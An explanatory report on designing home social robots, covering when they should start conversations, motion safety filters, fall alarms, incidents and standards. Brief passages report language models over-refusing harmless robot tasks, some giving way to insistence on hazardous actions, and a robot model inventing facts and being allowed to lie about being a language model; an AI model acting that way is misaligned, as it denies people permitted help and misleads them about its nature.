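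The two human operators had the same instructions but disagreed about timing. One never interrupted anybody at work, while the other sometimes sent the robot in just as a person was finishing. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which is about AI in group chats, treats such lasting disagreement as real variation in what people want rather than error. People also reacted differently when the household system in *EgoAsk* (2026) asked them questions while they tidied. One enjoyed chatting during the work and felt more interrupted by questions afterwards, but another found the many detailed questions a bit disruptive, so a single threshold will not suit both.

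The best evidence from everyday life comes from *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2020). For a week, smart speakers in 20 shared dormitory rooms asked 40 students whether it was a good time to talk. The students said yes in 53% of 3,500 answers. A roommate's presence made little difference (50% yes, compared with 55% when alone), but the students' activity mattered much more. They said yes 72% of the time while watching videos but only 18% when a random prompt caught them studying. When the speaker detected movement as they were about to start studying, they said yes 73% of the time, although this comes from only 41 answers.

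These students were answering a harmless question in front of someone they lived with. They might have objected more to a robot that mentioned their social-skills training in front of a guest.

### When silent signals cause problems

A robot may disturb people just by turning its head. *The Robot in the Room* (2023) describes an experiment in which people made decisions more slowly when a robot made eye contact with them. The coaching robot can turn its head back, but an owner who was reading may already have lost his place. Teenagers and adults who identified as autistic told Trevisan, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *How do adults and teens with self-declared Autism Spectrum Disorder*, that eye contact could feel invasive and overwhelming. A robot that turned to face them might bother them more than one that quietly said "hello" while facing the wall.

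An older owner may not notice the robot turning its head. *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot* (2026) cites research showing that the ability to follow another's gaze declines with age. If the owner doesn't react, the robot will stay silent even if he would have liked to talk. A soft sound might help. Cha and colleagues added a short chime before the speaker's question because its voice had startled a participant in a pilot test. A visitor would hear the chime too, but it wouldn't reveal anything private.

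Gaze is also an unreliable sign of willingness. Tönsing, Schiller and colleagues (2025), in *Altered interactive dynamics of gaze behavior during face-to-face interaction in autistic individuals*, tracked the eyes of 37 autistic men and 37 other men during a conversation. The autistic men made less eye contact, mainly because they broke it off more often. But only 20 of them looked at their partner's eyes less than the typical range for the other group, so lowering the gaze requirement for every autistic user would be wrong for many. Autistic adults may also make eye contact on purpose because other people expect it, so their gaze may reflect effort more than a wish to talk. Garvey, Ryan and Murphy (2024), in *Deliberate and Self-Conscious Adaptation of Eye-Contact by Autistic Adults*, interviewed nine people about doing this.

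The coaching robot's owners are practising eye contact, so if it waited for sustained eye contact before starting, the owners who most needed the practice would get the least. It could instead accept a word, a wave or a tap on its case, whichever the owner chose during setup.

### From the doorway to the living room

The students in the dormitory study said yes 98% of the time when they had just come back from outside, but only 37% of the time when they were about to go out. A robot at the front door can use approach and dwell time to help tell whether someone is arriving or leaving.

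These cues are much less useful in a living room. An owner on the sofa stays nearby all evening, so he meets the dwell requirement without showing any interest, and he has no reason to approach. That leaves gaze and speech, and a television can make both unreliable. Watching a television next to the robot may look much like watching the robot.

Changes in activity, such as the owner putting down a book or coming back from the kitchen, may work better. The dormitory speaker detected movement just by comparing photographs taken three seconds apart. But students said yes to only 60% of the prompts triggered by movement, compared with 51% of the random ones, partly because many of the movements were people leaving. The robot would need to recognise the kind of change.

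Another approach is to agree on a time in advance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend scheduled interactions over ad hoc ones because routines make a robot more predictable and keep people more engaged. The coaching robot's owner has already given general permission by setting aside six to seven each evening. The robot still has to check whether something has come up, but it needs less evidence of interest than a robot greeting a stranger.

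Some owners ask to be interrupted. *A Social Robot for Improving Interruptions Tolerance and Employability* (2022) describes a home robot that deliberately interrupted autistic adults so they could practise dealing with interruptions at work. They used it for a week, enjoyed the training and got better at handling interruptions. If the robot had waited for a sign of interest each time, they could not have practised being interrupted unexpectedly.

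## Limiting movement when people may be near

A coaching robot that turns its head towards its owner can at worst annoy him. If it had wheels and drove to the sofa, it could hit his foot or run over the cat's tail. Movement therefore needs its own check, which has to run many times a second while the robot is moving.

The robot first measures its distance from surrounding objects with a depth camera or lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser light. When nothing is close, it can drive at its planned speed. As it nears an obstacle, it has to slow down, steer around it or stop. The right response also depends on what the obstacle is, because a toddler, unlike a sofa, can move into the robot's path.

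### The safety filter

Engineers often write *h* for the robot's remaining margin, which in the simplest case is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the gap that the robot must keep. The margin is zero when the robot is exactly at the limit and negative when it is too close. Such a function is called a control barrier function if the robot can always find a movement that satisfies this condition:

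rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

The robot may reduce its margin no faster than γ times the margin it has left, so a larger γ allows a faster approach. Suppose γ is 1 per second and the robot must keep 0.3 metres from its owner's feet. At 1.3 metres, the margin is 1 metre and the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second (m/s). At 0.5 metres, the limit falls to 0.2 m/s, and at 0.3 metres the robot may not come any closer.

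A safety filter checks each planned movement against this condition. If the plan satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it picks the permitted velocity *u* that is closest to the planned one:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*plan‖² subject to: rate of change of *h* ≥ −γ*h*

For example, the robot's planned path across the room might take it towards the cat at 0.6 m/s and sideways past it at 0.3 m/s. If the margin is 0.4 metres, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

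A motion filter can nearly always find an acceptable movement close to the one the robot planned. A dialogue monitor has to reject an unacceptable reply and request another, because no formula gives the nearest acceptable remark.

However, the smallest change to the robot's plan isn't always useful. If the robot is heading straight for someone, the plan contains no sideways movement, so the filter can only slow the robot until it stops in front of them. The robot then needs another rule to steer it around the person.

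### How far the robot travels before it stops

The basic condition assumes that the robot knows exactly where the obstacle is and can change speed instantly. A real robot needs room for its delays and errors:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the delay before it starts to brake, *a* is the rate at which it slows, and *e* is the possible error in the measured position. For example, a hypothetical robot moves at 0.5 m/s, starts to brake after 0.3 seconds, slows at 1 m/s², and has a possible position error of 10 centimetres. It travels 15 centimetres before braking and 12.5 centimetres while braking. With the position error added, it needs 37.5 centimetres of clearance.

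A child walking towards the robot at 1 m/s covers another 80 centimetres in the 0.8 seconds before the robot has stopped. The table shows the distance needed in each case, including one with a much longer delay:

| Robot's speed | Delay | Person standing still | Child approaching at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.38 m | 1.18 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.21 m | 0.76 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2 s | 1.23 m | 3.73 m |

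The designer can add this distance to the gap that the filter keeps.

The same calculation gives a safe speed for places where the robot can't see far. Near the half-open kitchen door, where it might see only 0.6 metres ahead, it could move at about 0.74 m/s and still stop for someone standing still. To stop in time for a child walking out at 1 m/s, it would have to slow to about 0.15 m/s. A careful robot will therefore pass the door slowly even when nobody is behind it.

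### Giving people more room than furniture

A filter that uses only distances treats a person the same way as a chair of the same size. The designer then has to either keep the robot far from everything, which makes a furnished room hard to cross, or let it pass people as closely as it passes table legs.

In *Safe-SAGE* (2026), Yang, Bena and colleagues describe a filter that sets the margin according to the kind of obstacle. The robot divides the five-by-five-metre area around it into five-centimetre squares and uses lidar and a depth camera to mark which squares are occupied. A small YOLO model finds people in the colour image, and the program labels their squares as human. The camera covers only part of the room, so when a person moves out of view, a tracker follows them with the lidar and keeps the label on them.

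Each kind of obstacle then repels the robot with a set strength. Stronger repulsion makes the filter react earlier and leaves a wider margin. The researchers chose the strengths by hand, using 1.7 for people and 0.5 for objects in one experiment. A separate setting pushes the robot sideways around people, so it tends to pass them on the same side instead of stopping in front of them.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. In one test, a person walked towards the robot until it was trapped between the person and three walls. With an ordinary filter, which gave people and walls the same strength of 1.0, the robot settled almost exactly in the middle of the free space. Safe-SAGE made it settle about 32 centimetres further from the person.

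A second test measured how far to the wrong side of a person the robot could start and still pass on the preferred side. With Safe-SAGE, the robot could start up to 75 centimetres to the wrong side, whereas with the ordinary filter it had to start at least 10 centimetres to the preferred side.

The robot gave people more room, but these results don't show that it hit fewer of them, because the ordinary filter was also built to avoid collisions. Yang and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran. The robot gained the extra 32 centimetres by moving closer to the walls, which may not be possible in a narrow hallway at home.

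The researchers also tested the system in a hallway with pedestrians, an open area with noisy sensor data and a crowded cafeteria, and ran it on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They report that the robot stayed safe in all the physical trials. None of these places was a home, where the robot would encounter people lying on the floor, pets and half-open doors.

### When recognition is wrong or missing

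Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a robot that follows their filter never leaves the safe area. The proof covers a simplified robot that faces in a fixed direction and can change its velocity instantly. They also point out that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the robot's map, which can be wrong in two ways.

The sensors may miss an obstacle, as lidar often does with glass. The program then marks the obstacle's squares as free, so the filter rates the movement as safe and lets the robot drive into a glass coffee table.

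Alternatively, the sensors may detect a person whom the program doesn't recognise as one, such as someone who has fallen behind the sofa. The robot will still avoid them, but only by as much as it avoids furniture. With the strengths from the experiment, an unrecognised person would repel the robot at 0.5, half as strongly as under the ordinary filter. Recognition therefore gives more room to the people it identifies and less to those it misses.

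By default, a home robot could keep as far from every obstacle as it would from a person until its program has identified the obstacle as furniture. It would then take a wide path around a coat behind the kitchen door, which usually adds only a few seconds.

The designer can also set a lower confidence cut-off for limiting movement than for counting people. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, the robot would slow down for the sleeve, which has a confidence of 0.4, but would not count it as a person.

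Moving people are harder to allow for. Safe-SAGE predicts where they will be by assuming they keep the same speed and direction. This is reasonable for adults in a hallway but much less so for a child chasing a ball.

### Why the stop should not wait for a language model

A language model that can process images may interpret a room better than a filter does. It could infer from a walking frame beside the armchair that someone in the room is unsteady and needs more space. But these models are slow. If the robot described in the table had to wait two seconds for a model's output, it would travel a metre before it started to brake.

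Safe-SAGE updates its map about 15 times a second, and its short-range planner runs 100 times a second. Yang and colleagues argue that language models respond too slowly for direct use at this level. They plan to add language-model reasoning later.

A sensible design would let the language model adjust settings that change slowly, such as how much room to leave around the armchair. A simple program would enforce a minimum distance that the model could increase but never reduce. If the model gave a bad answer or none at all, the robot might be clumsy or slow, but it would still stop at the minimum distance.

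The stop also has to run on the robot itself. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit for factories and warehouses, learned this when it put a safety controller outside the robot. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, communication problems could make the robot fall over, creating a new danger.

### Stopping without falling over

A robot on wheels usually stays upright when its power goes off, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting the power can drop a heavy machine onto whoever is beside it.

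Agility Robotics responded by putting a separate safety computer inside Digit, which can step in if the main control system makes a mistake. It also added a category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after the robot has slowed down, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the power stays on until Digit can stop without falling. The disadvantage is that the robot keeps moving briefly after somebody presses the stop button, so people need to be further away.

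These measures were not enough for Digit to work among people, and the company kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers. In September 2026 it presented Digit 5, which it designed to work without them. The company says the robot reacts to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). When a person comes round a corner in a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees, which greatly reduces how far it could fall.

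Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 also uses sounds and lights or other visual signals to warn people that it is about to move. Koetsier's *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (2026) describes two further layers outside the robot: a hand-held device for stopping it and systems that extend its awareness beyond its own sensors. The robot is due to ship in 2027, so there is no record yet of how often it fails to detect someone or sits down unnecessarily.

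Sitting down when someone is near suits a robot in a warehouse, where people pass by and the robot can get up again. In a living room, people stay for hours, and the robot would have to stay seated the whole time. If it sat down in a hallway, it might block someone with a walking frame.

Agility Robotics accepts that homes will need far more advanced technology and stronger evidence of safety than factories. Its chief business officer said that the way into the home "is through industry", according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. The same article describes humanoids with legs as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. Agility sells factory robots, so it has an interest in arguing that industry should come before the home, but its robots' difficulties with falling support the argument.

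Other makers are entering homes sooner. 1X already sells NEO, which it markets as doing basic tasks by itself, with a remote human operator handling chores it has not learned. An operator can recognise a child at once, but the video lags and the connection can fail, so the robot still needs to be able to stop by itself. Humanoid shipments are also growing quickly, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected total of around 82,000 in 2026, according to Rachman and colleagues.

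### When caution keeps the robot from finishing

Suppose the robot is bringing its owner a glass of water from the kitchen. If it stops whenever something within 1.2 metres might be a person, it will stop every time it nears a coat hanging on a hook, and it won't deliver the water until someone moves the coat.

A speed limit works better than a stop here. At 0.15 m/s, the robot takes about 13 seconds to cover the two metres around the door, compared with four seconds at 0.5 m/s. The robot still loses time because of the mistake about the coat, but it finishes the job.

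Slowing down doesn't help when people really are in the way on every side. Every route looks too risky, so the robot stands still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Standing still isn't always safe. For example, the robot may need to move away from someone stepping backwards with a tray. The condition on *h* can require it to do so, because either one's movement can shrink the margin.

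In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explains that mobile warehouse carts stay safe mainly by avoiding contact. They monitor their distance from people and stop when someone gets too close. But robots with arms, such as humanoids, are useful because they can touch things, so they can't follow a rule against all contact.

To hand over the glass, the robot has to bring its hand close to the owner's. The designer has to allow slow, gentle contact between the hands while keeping the rest of the arm away from the owner's face. Wise distinguishes "cooperative" safety, where a person and a robot share a space but don't touch the same things, from "collaborative" safety, where both can hold the same object. Agility designed its new robot, Digit 5, for cooperative safety, so it isn't meant to hand objects to people.

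### Robots that have struck people

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot reportedly kicked a boy in the abdomen during a public performance in Xinjiang, China. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says the robot was doing martial-arts moves close to children, with no clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed. The robot was probably a Unitree G1, but nobody has established exactly why it kicked him. His parents reported the incident to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026).

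The cause is unknown: a person detector may have failed, an operator may have made a mistake, or the robot may have had no person detector at all. In any of these cases, a barrier or an empty zone wider than the reach of the robot's kick would have protected the boy. A safety filter for a robot with limbs likewise has to measure distance from wherever an arm or leg might reach, not from the middle of the body.

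OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a G1 had also kicked an engineer while copying human movements during a test in China. Wheeled robots can cause injuries too. The AI Incident Database lists a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016.

None of these events happened in a home, and a list of incidents can't show how often robots hurt people, since it leaves out the hours robots spent near people without hurting anyone.

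### What standards and the law require

ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots in homes. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. A second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots.

The draft bases its safety requirements on the conditions under which people and robots come into physical contact. It also covers functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. DIN's *Robotics* (2024) describes the draft as a complement to ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots.

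Robots that must actively balance don't fully fit this system. A standard for them, ISO 25785-1, is in development, but it covers industrial mobile robots, according to Agility Robotics, which is helping to write it. Makers of walking robots for homes may therefore have to borrow from a standard written for factories. ISO standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding and, according to BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*, applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027. Until then, new machines must follow a 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The Regulation covers autonomous mobile machines but excludes many household appliances that fall under other EU product laws, so a maker must first establish which rules apply to its robot.

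Manufacturers must meet the Regulation's health and safety requirements, and an outside body must assess products in six higher-risk categories. According to a European Parliament summary, these categories include any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A robot that relies on a learned person detector to trigger its safety stop might fall into this category, while one that stops when a simple sensor measures a short distance would not.

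Many detectors stop learning before they leave the factory, so it isn't clear that they count as "self-evolving". Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* reads the term broadly and concludes that it covers AI-based safety systems. If that is right, a manufacturer could have a reason to keep learned recognition out of the basic stop and use it only to widen the safety margin.

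The EU's AI Act could have imposed a second set of requirements on the same systems. A law that came into force on 27 July 2026 prevents much of this overlap by moving the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains.

These rules deal mostly with physical harm. The stated scope of the new ISO 13482 doesn't mention whether a robot should start a conversation or what it may reveal in front of a guest. The Machinery Regulation goes a little further. Its safety requirements refer to psychological stress from interacting with a machine and call for some autonomous machines to respond to people appropriately, but they don't give manufacturers a way to test whether a robot interrupts too often.

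*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or social and ethical questions. But a robot may be able to hurt someone without touching them. TVB News reports that an elderly woman in Macao went to hospital after a robot startled her. Even if a robot stays much farther from a person than the distance it needs to stop, it could still frighten them if they hadn't heard it come in.

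## What each kind of mistake costs people at home

Few researchers have counted false permissions or false blocks in homes. Most of the evidence comes from small trials that measured related outcomes, such as missed sessions or how comfortable people felt, and from other technology, such as fall alarms. In interviews, people also describe what they fear, which may not happen.

### Unwelcome company

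Amazon's engineers made both kinds of mistake with Astro, a wheeled household robot designed to keep people company. Lee, Atrash and colleagues describe several versions of it in *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to be near people*. The first version went to the room where people had used it most, and sometimes waited there alone. An experimental version drove from room to room until it found somebody, which users called disruptive and excessive. The engineers then limited the search to three rooms.

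Employees tried the limited search and the first version in their homes, for at least a week each. While people were at home, Astro detected them 18% of the time with the limited search and 11% with the first version. Users were more satisfied with the limited search, and they didn't ask Astro to move around less even though it made more effort to find them. However, only six people gave usable feedback, all of them worked on Astro, and everyone tried the first version first. With the limited search, Astro also turned to face people, which may explain some of their satisfaction.

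A robot that speaks can be more intrusive than a phone. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* (2020) points out that people can glance at a notification, ignore it or switch notifications off. A spoken remark takes their attention before they have decided whether to listen.

In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, 14 people aged 66 to 88 who lived alone kept a conversational robot for 48 hours. Their discomfort rose by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale, and they trusted robots' advice less than before. But their anxiety about robots fell slightly, so people may get used to being near one even if they don't enjoy it. The robot did not interpret anything they said, which may have bothered them more than the timing of its speech. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the discomfort came from bad timing.

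Evidence of serious fright consists mostly of single news reports, such as the one about the woman in Macao.

People also fear that a robot will embarrass them in front of others. Some older adults in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* were ashamed of having one at all, because visitors might think they needed care. Safety checks can't prevent this, since visitors can get that impression even when the robot is silent. One carer thought a smaller robot would be less embarrassing.

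Personal talk in front of family can go well, though. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, lent a tabletop robot to nine people with dementia for a week. It led them through cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses pictures, sayings and conversation to exercise memory and language. When it asked one man whether he had ever ridden a motorbike, his daughter was surprised to learn that he had, before she was born. A gate that blocked personal questions whenever two people were present would have prevented that conversation. However, another participant asked whether her name was "going to be everywhere", and the researchers attributed her withdrawal to privacy concerns. Nobody knows how often robots actually tell visitors something private, because trials this small and short would rarely catch it.

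Bad advice can also cause harm. In *Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction*, Pinto-Bernal, Biondina and Belpaeme (2025) tested a humanoid robot running ChatGPT 3.5 in the homes of seven older adults and found that it persistently invented facts. A false statement about medication could do much more harm than one about Paris. The researchers also let the model lie about being a language model, because admitting it spoiled the sense of companionship. A dialogue monitor meant to hide this fact would block a true answer to a question that some users might seriously want to ask.

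### Missed practice and conversation

The robot in the dementia trial never started a session. Someone had to unlock a tablet and press a button, so the robot could hardly interrupt anybody at a bad moment. The nine participants completed 31 sessions, some of them on the same day, and did none on 37 of the 63 days. Akinrintoyo and Salomons recorded the reasons:

| Reason | Missed sessions | Example |
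|---|---|---|
| No carer available | 10 | A man's children visited too rarely to help him start |
| Technical failure | 8 | The home's internet connection was unreliable |
| Loss of interest | 7 | A woman gave up because the system responded slowly |
| Trouble with the tablet | 6 | A woman could not make the swipe that unlocked it |
| Other priorities | 6 | Grandchildren were visiting |

People clearly had better things to do in only the last six missed sessions. They missed up to 16 others, in the rows about carers and the tablet, because they had trouble starting the robot without help. If the robot had offered sessions aloud, people might have attended some of these, but it would sometimes have risked asking at a bad time. Making the user start everything therefore prevents interruptions, but it shifts the work onto carers and fails people who have no carer nearby.

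The harm from missed sessions is less certain. Earlier trials found that this kind of therapy improves cognition and quality of life, but Akinrintoyo and Salomons didn't measure cognitive change during their week. Four of the nine participants asked to keep the robot for longer, so a missed session was probably a loss for them at least.

A robot can also run a session but leave out the part people engage with most. *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy* (2026) analyses conversations from Co-STAR. People spoke for about 70% longer when the robot asked about their own lives than when it asked something generic, and 29% of their answers to personal prompts were positive in tone, compared with 14% for generic prompts. The comparison is a little unfair because many generic prompts were tasks, and naming a landmark takes fewer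 words than describing a career. Even so, a monitor that blocked personal subjects to protect privacy would remove much of what people most wanted to talk about.

Some people lose interest even when nothing goes wrong. *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness*, a review of research on social robots for older adults, found three studies in which enjoyment, or the sense that the robot was acting for itself, declined over time. If an owner stops answering after a month, the designer can't assume the gate was too strict or too lenient, because the conversations may have become dull.

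### Refusing harmless requests

A language model can cause a false block by refusing a harmless request before any gate or monitor acts. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions and 270 harmless ones with similar wording. On average, the models refused 12% of the harmless instructions. Most refused fewer than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost half.

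Across all 72 models, those that refused more harmful instructions did not tend to refuse more harmless ones, but they did among the seven Claude models and among the seven Gemini models. A designer who switches to a better family of models might therefore reduce both kinds of mistake, while one who picks a stricter version from the same family may get a robot that obeys fewer harmful instructions but refuses more harmless ones.

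Adding a reminder to the prompt worked badly. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models to be responsible, the models' rate of unethical responses to harmful instructions fell only from 90% to 85%. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to 96%. It would have been useless as an attendant, and a designer who tested only harmful requests would have missed the problem.

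*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes these refusals to safety training, which teaches a model to associate certain wording with refusal. The model then rejects harmless requests that resemble that wording. An owner who asks how to kill the moths in his wardrobe might get a refusal because of the word "kill". Further training on harmless requests with similar wording greatly reduced these refusals while keeping a strong defence against attacks.

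Current models seem to refuse less in kitchens than in laboratories. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven robot tasks, either as questions to answer or with control of a simulated robot arm. Each task had a hazardous version and a harmless one. In the hazardous version of one task, a family member wants a knife moved off the chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The harmless version replaces the knife with a wooden spoon.

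OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra left between 19% and 28% of the harmless tasks undone. Most of these were laboratory tasks, where the models often stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. In the household tasks, they left only 4% and 6% undone. Some failures happened because the simulated arm couldn't reach or grasp something, rather than from caution.

The cautious GPT models were also safe, carrying out the hazardous action in at most 10% of episodes in any setting and never giving way when the operator insisted. Three models with downloadable weights carried it out in 80% to 90% of episodes with the simulated arm. When Claude Fable 5.2 directed the robot step by step, it almost never acted on the first request, but it gave way to insistence in about a quarter of those episodes. Models that gave way usually did so after a simple reassurance, even though the operator gave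 no sign of understanding the danger.

A robot can often respond safely without refusing. When Alt added a safe option, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 53% of the step-by-step episodes. The GPT models took it in 16% and declined or asked a question in the rest. A robot that puts the knife on the worktop avoids both mistakes, so the number of refusals alone is a poor measure of how safe or useful a model is.

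### How an annoying robot could become unsafe

So far, the costs of false permissions look mostly small, such as irritation and some discomfort, but Menon and Holthaus argued in *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?* (2019) that they can add up to something worse.

Menon and Holthaus start from the limits of what an assistive robot can do about danger. If someone leaves the oven on, the robot usually doesn't switch it off but tells the person, who has to get up and do it. The warning therefore helps only if the person is willing to listen. In their view, this willingness depends on the robot's "social credibility", meaning how well it follows the social norms of the home. Interrupting too often or at bad moments lowers that credibility. Once it drops below what they call the disengagement threshold, the person ignores the robot or switches it off, and so misses the urgent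 warnings as well as the trivial ones.

Another, less obvious danger is that a robot that often makes mistakes could distract people from a real hazard. Airline pilots whose automation did something unexpected have tried to correct the automation instead of dealing with the situation. Likewise, a person who hears "The oven is on" from a robot with a history of mistakes might start fiddling with the robot instead of checking the oven.

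If the argument is right, a false permission can contribute to a missed emergency hours later. Menon and Holthaus recommend that a robot close to the threshold delay its routine prompts, lower its voice, or approach the person and wait for them to start the interaction. They also caution that if a robot gives only warnings, people may come to see it as an alarm clock and switch it off without a second thought. Friendly conversation helps people pay attention to warnings, so blocking too much of it could also make the robot less safe.

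Most of the evidence in this 2019 position paper came from other settings. For example, drivers wanted to be able to switch off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was useful.

In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian then tested the idea with 30 people who solved Sudoku puzzles in a real house. A mobile robot interrupted to tell them that the oven was on, that some power plugs were on (twice), and that another robot was overheating. For half of the participants, it said "Excuse me?" and kept a polite distance. For the other half, it said "Hey!", passed too close and held its head down. Both groups received the same warnings and could choose whether to act on them.

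People with the polite robot acted on the warnings more often, especially the second time it mentioned the plugs. Some people with the rude robot got up, looked and did nothing. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference and called the experiment preliminary. The two robots were also rated fairly similarly for likeability, at 3.96 and 3.58 out of 5, so the rude one may not have been rude enough to test the argument.

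The experiment also didn't test the central step, which is whether people lose patience after weeks of pointless interruptions. Each person spent only one session with the robot, and all its warnings were true. The best hint about repetition is that fewer people responded to the second plug warning than to the first. People may have tired of the robot or decided that plugs aren't dangerous.

Menon later wrote in *Considering human/machine interactions* that the link between social credibility and safety "has been demonstrated in an experimental study". The experiment doesn't establish that link, though the argument for it is plausible and the results trend in the expected direction.

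Newer work supports the recommended remedy more than the argument itself. *See Something, Say Something* (2026) describes a robot that matches its warnings to the severity of the hazard. It gave fewer unnecessary alarms than a version with fixed priorities, and 78% of participants preferred it. But the participants were university volunteers who watched as bystanders and didn't have to deal with the hazards.

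### False alarms and missed emergencies

False alarms accumulate quickly with fall detectors, which are usually small motion sensors that a person wears. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* tested several methods on recordings of real falls. One method correctly dismissed 95.5% of the movements that were not falls, but it still produced more than five false alarms an hour because people move so much. The most promising method caught over 80% of falls and gave one false alarm every two hours.

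At that rate, someone who wore the device for 16 hours a day would set off about 240 false alarms a month. If she also had one fall a month, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. Her daughter would probably stop rushing to the phone within a few days.

This is the strongest reason to take Menon and Holthaus seriously, although it shows only how many false alarms there are, not how people respond to them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that care staff may disable a system whose alerts add to their work, and recommend that developers report false alarms per day and the burden on staff as well as accuracy. A system can also stop working without anyone being annoyed by it. One man in the dementia trial, who liked the robot more than almost anyone else did, unplugged it and lost two days of sessions, and a fall alarm on the robot would have been off for those two days as well.

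The opposite mistake, missing a real fall, can leave someone stuck on the floor. About half of older adults who fall can't get up without help, even if they aren't injured, according to *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*. Lying on the floor for a long time often leads to dehydration, muscle damage and fear of falling again. These are established medical harms, unlike most of the harms people attribute to social robots.

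Unlike a sensor, a talking robot can ask "Are you all right?" before it calls anyone. With most false alarms, the owner would then only have to give a short answer, and her daughter wouldn't be disturbed. But most people would lose patience with eight such questions a day, so the robot would still need a better detector.

The robot also mustn't mistake a call for help for television. The social-presence classifier sometimes labels live talk as media, and it could mislabel a single shout during a talk show because the shout would fill only part of a five-second sample. This risk is inferred from how the classifier works, not from a recorded accident, but it is easy to avoid. The robot can use the media label to decide whether to start a chat, and run a separate emergency check that includes sound labeled as media.

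### The same silence costs people different amounts

The coaching robot can make up for a skipped chat half an hour later. Other tasks are less forgiving:

| Task | If the robot acts wrongly | If it wrongly does nothing | Can it try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | Irritation, or embarrassment before a guest | Less company or practice | Usually, the same evening |
| Medication reminder | Irritation, or a second dose if the person forgets taking the first | A late or missed dose | Only while the dose is still safe to take |
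| Check after a possible fall | An unnecessary question or call | Hours on the floor | Each delay adds to the harm |

The medication reminder is the hardest of these to judge because either mistake can affect someone's health. The harm also depends on the medicine, since a vitamin tablet can wait until tomorrow but some heart drugs shouldn't.

The effect of a mistake depends on the person as well as the task. One man in the dementia trial saw his children, friends and professional carers so often that the robot added little, and he said it would be "a different story" if he lived alone. A woman who lived alone talked to it in the morning and sometimes before bed. A skipped session would hardly have affected him, but she would have lost a good part of her conversation for the day.

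The time of day matters too, but not in the same way for everyone. *Exploring the Presence of Humanoid Social Robots at Home* recorded 506 interactions between four older adults and a robot over two weeks. All four liked to use it between two and five in the afternoon, and most stopped after nine in the evening, which suggests that a companion should be quiet at night. But a robot that stayed quiet would fail someone with dementia who gets up confused at three in the morning. One professional in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) hoped that a robot could persuade such a person to go back to bed without waking the carer, because this might let the person live at home for longer.

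### What residents, carers and families want

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked 23 people connected with a nursing home (residents, carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders) about a robot that would take residents to therapy. The participants raised safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy. They also raised calmness, which designers seldom list as a goal, though even an accurate and polite robot can make a home feel hectic.

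These values conflict in practice. Zhong and Schmiedel describe research by Kim and colleagues, who presented carers and medical staff with the case of an older person who needs fall monitoring in the bathroom but wants the camera off. The medical staff were more concerned with dignity and respecting the request to stop filming. The carers saw watching as part of their duty, even if the person lost some dignity. The two groups reached similar decisions about someone who ignored a robot's reminders to take medicine.

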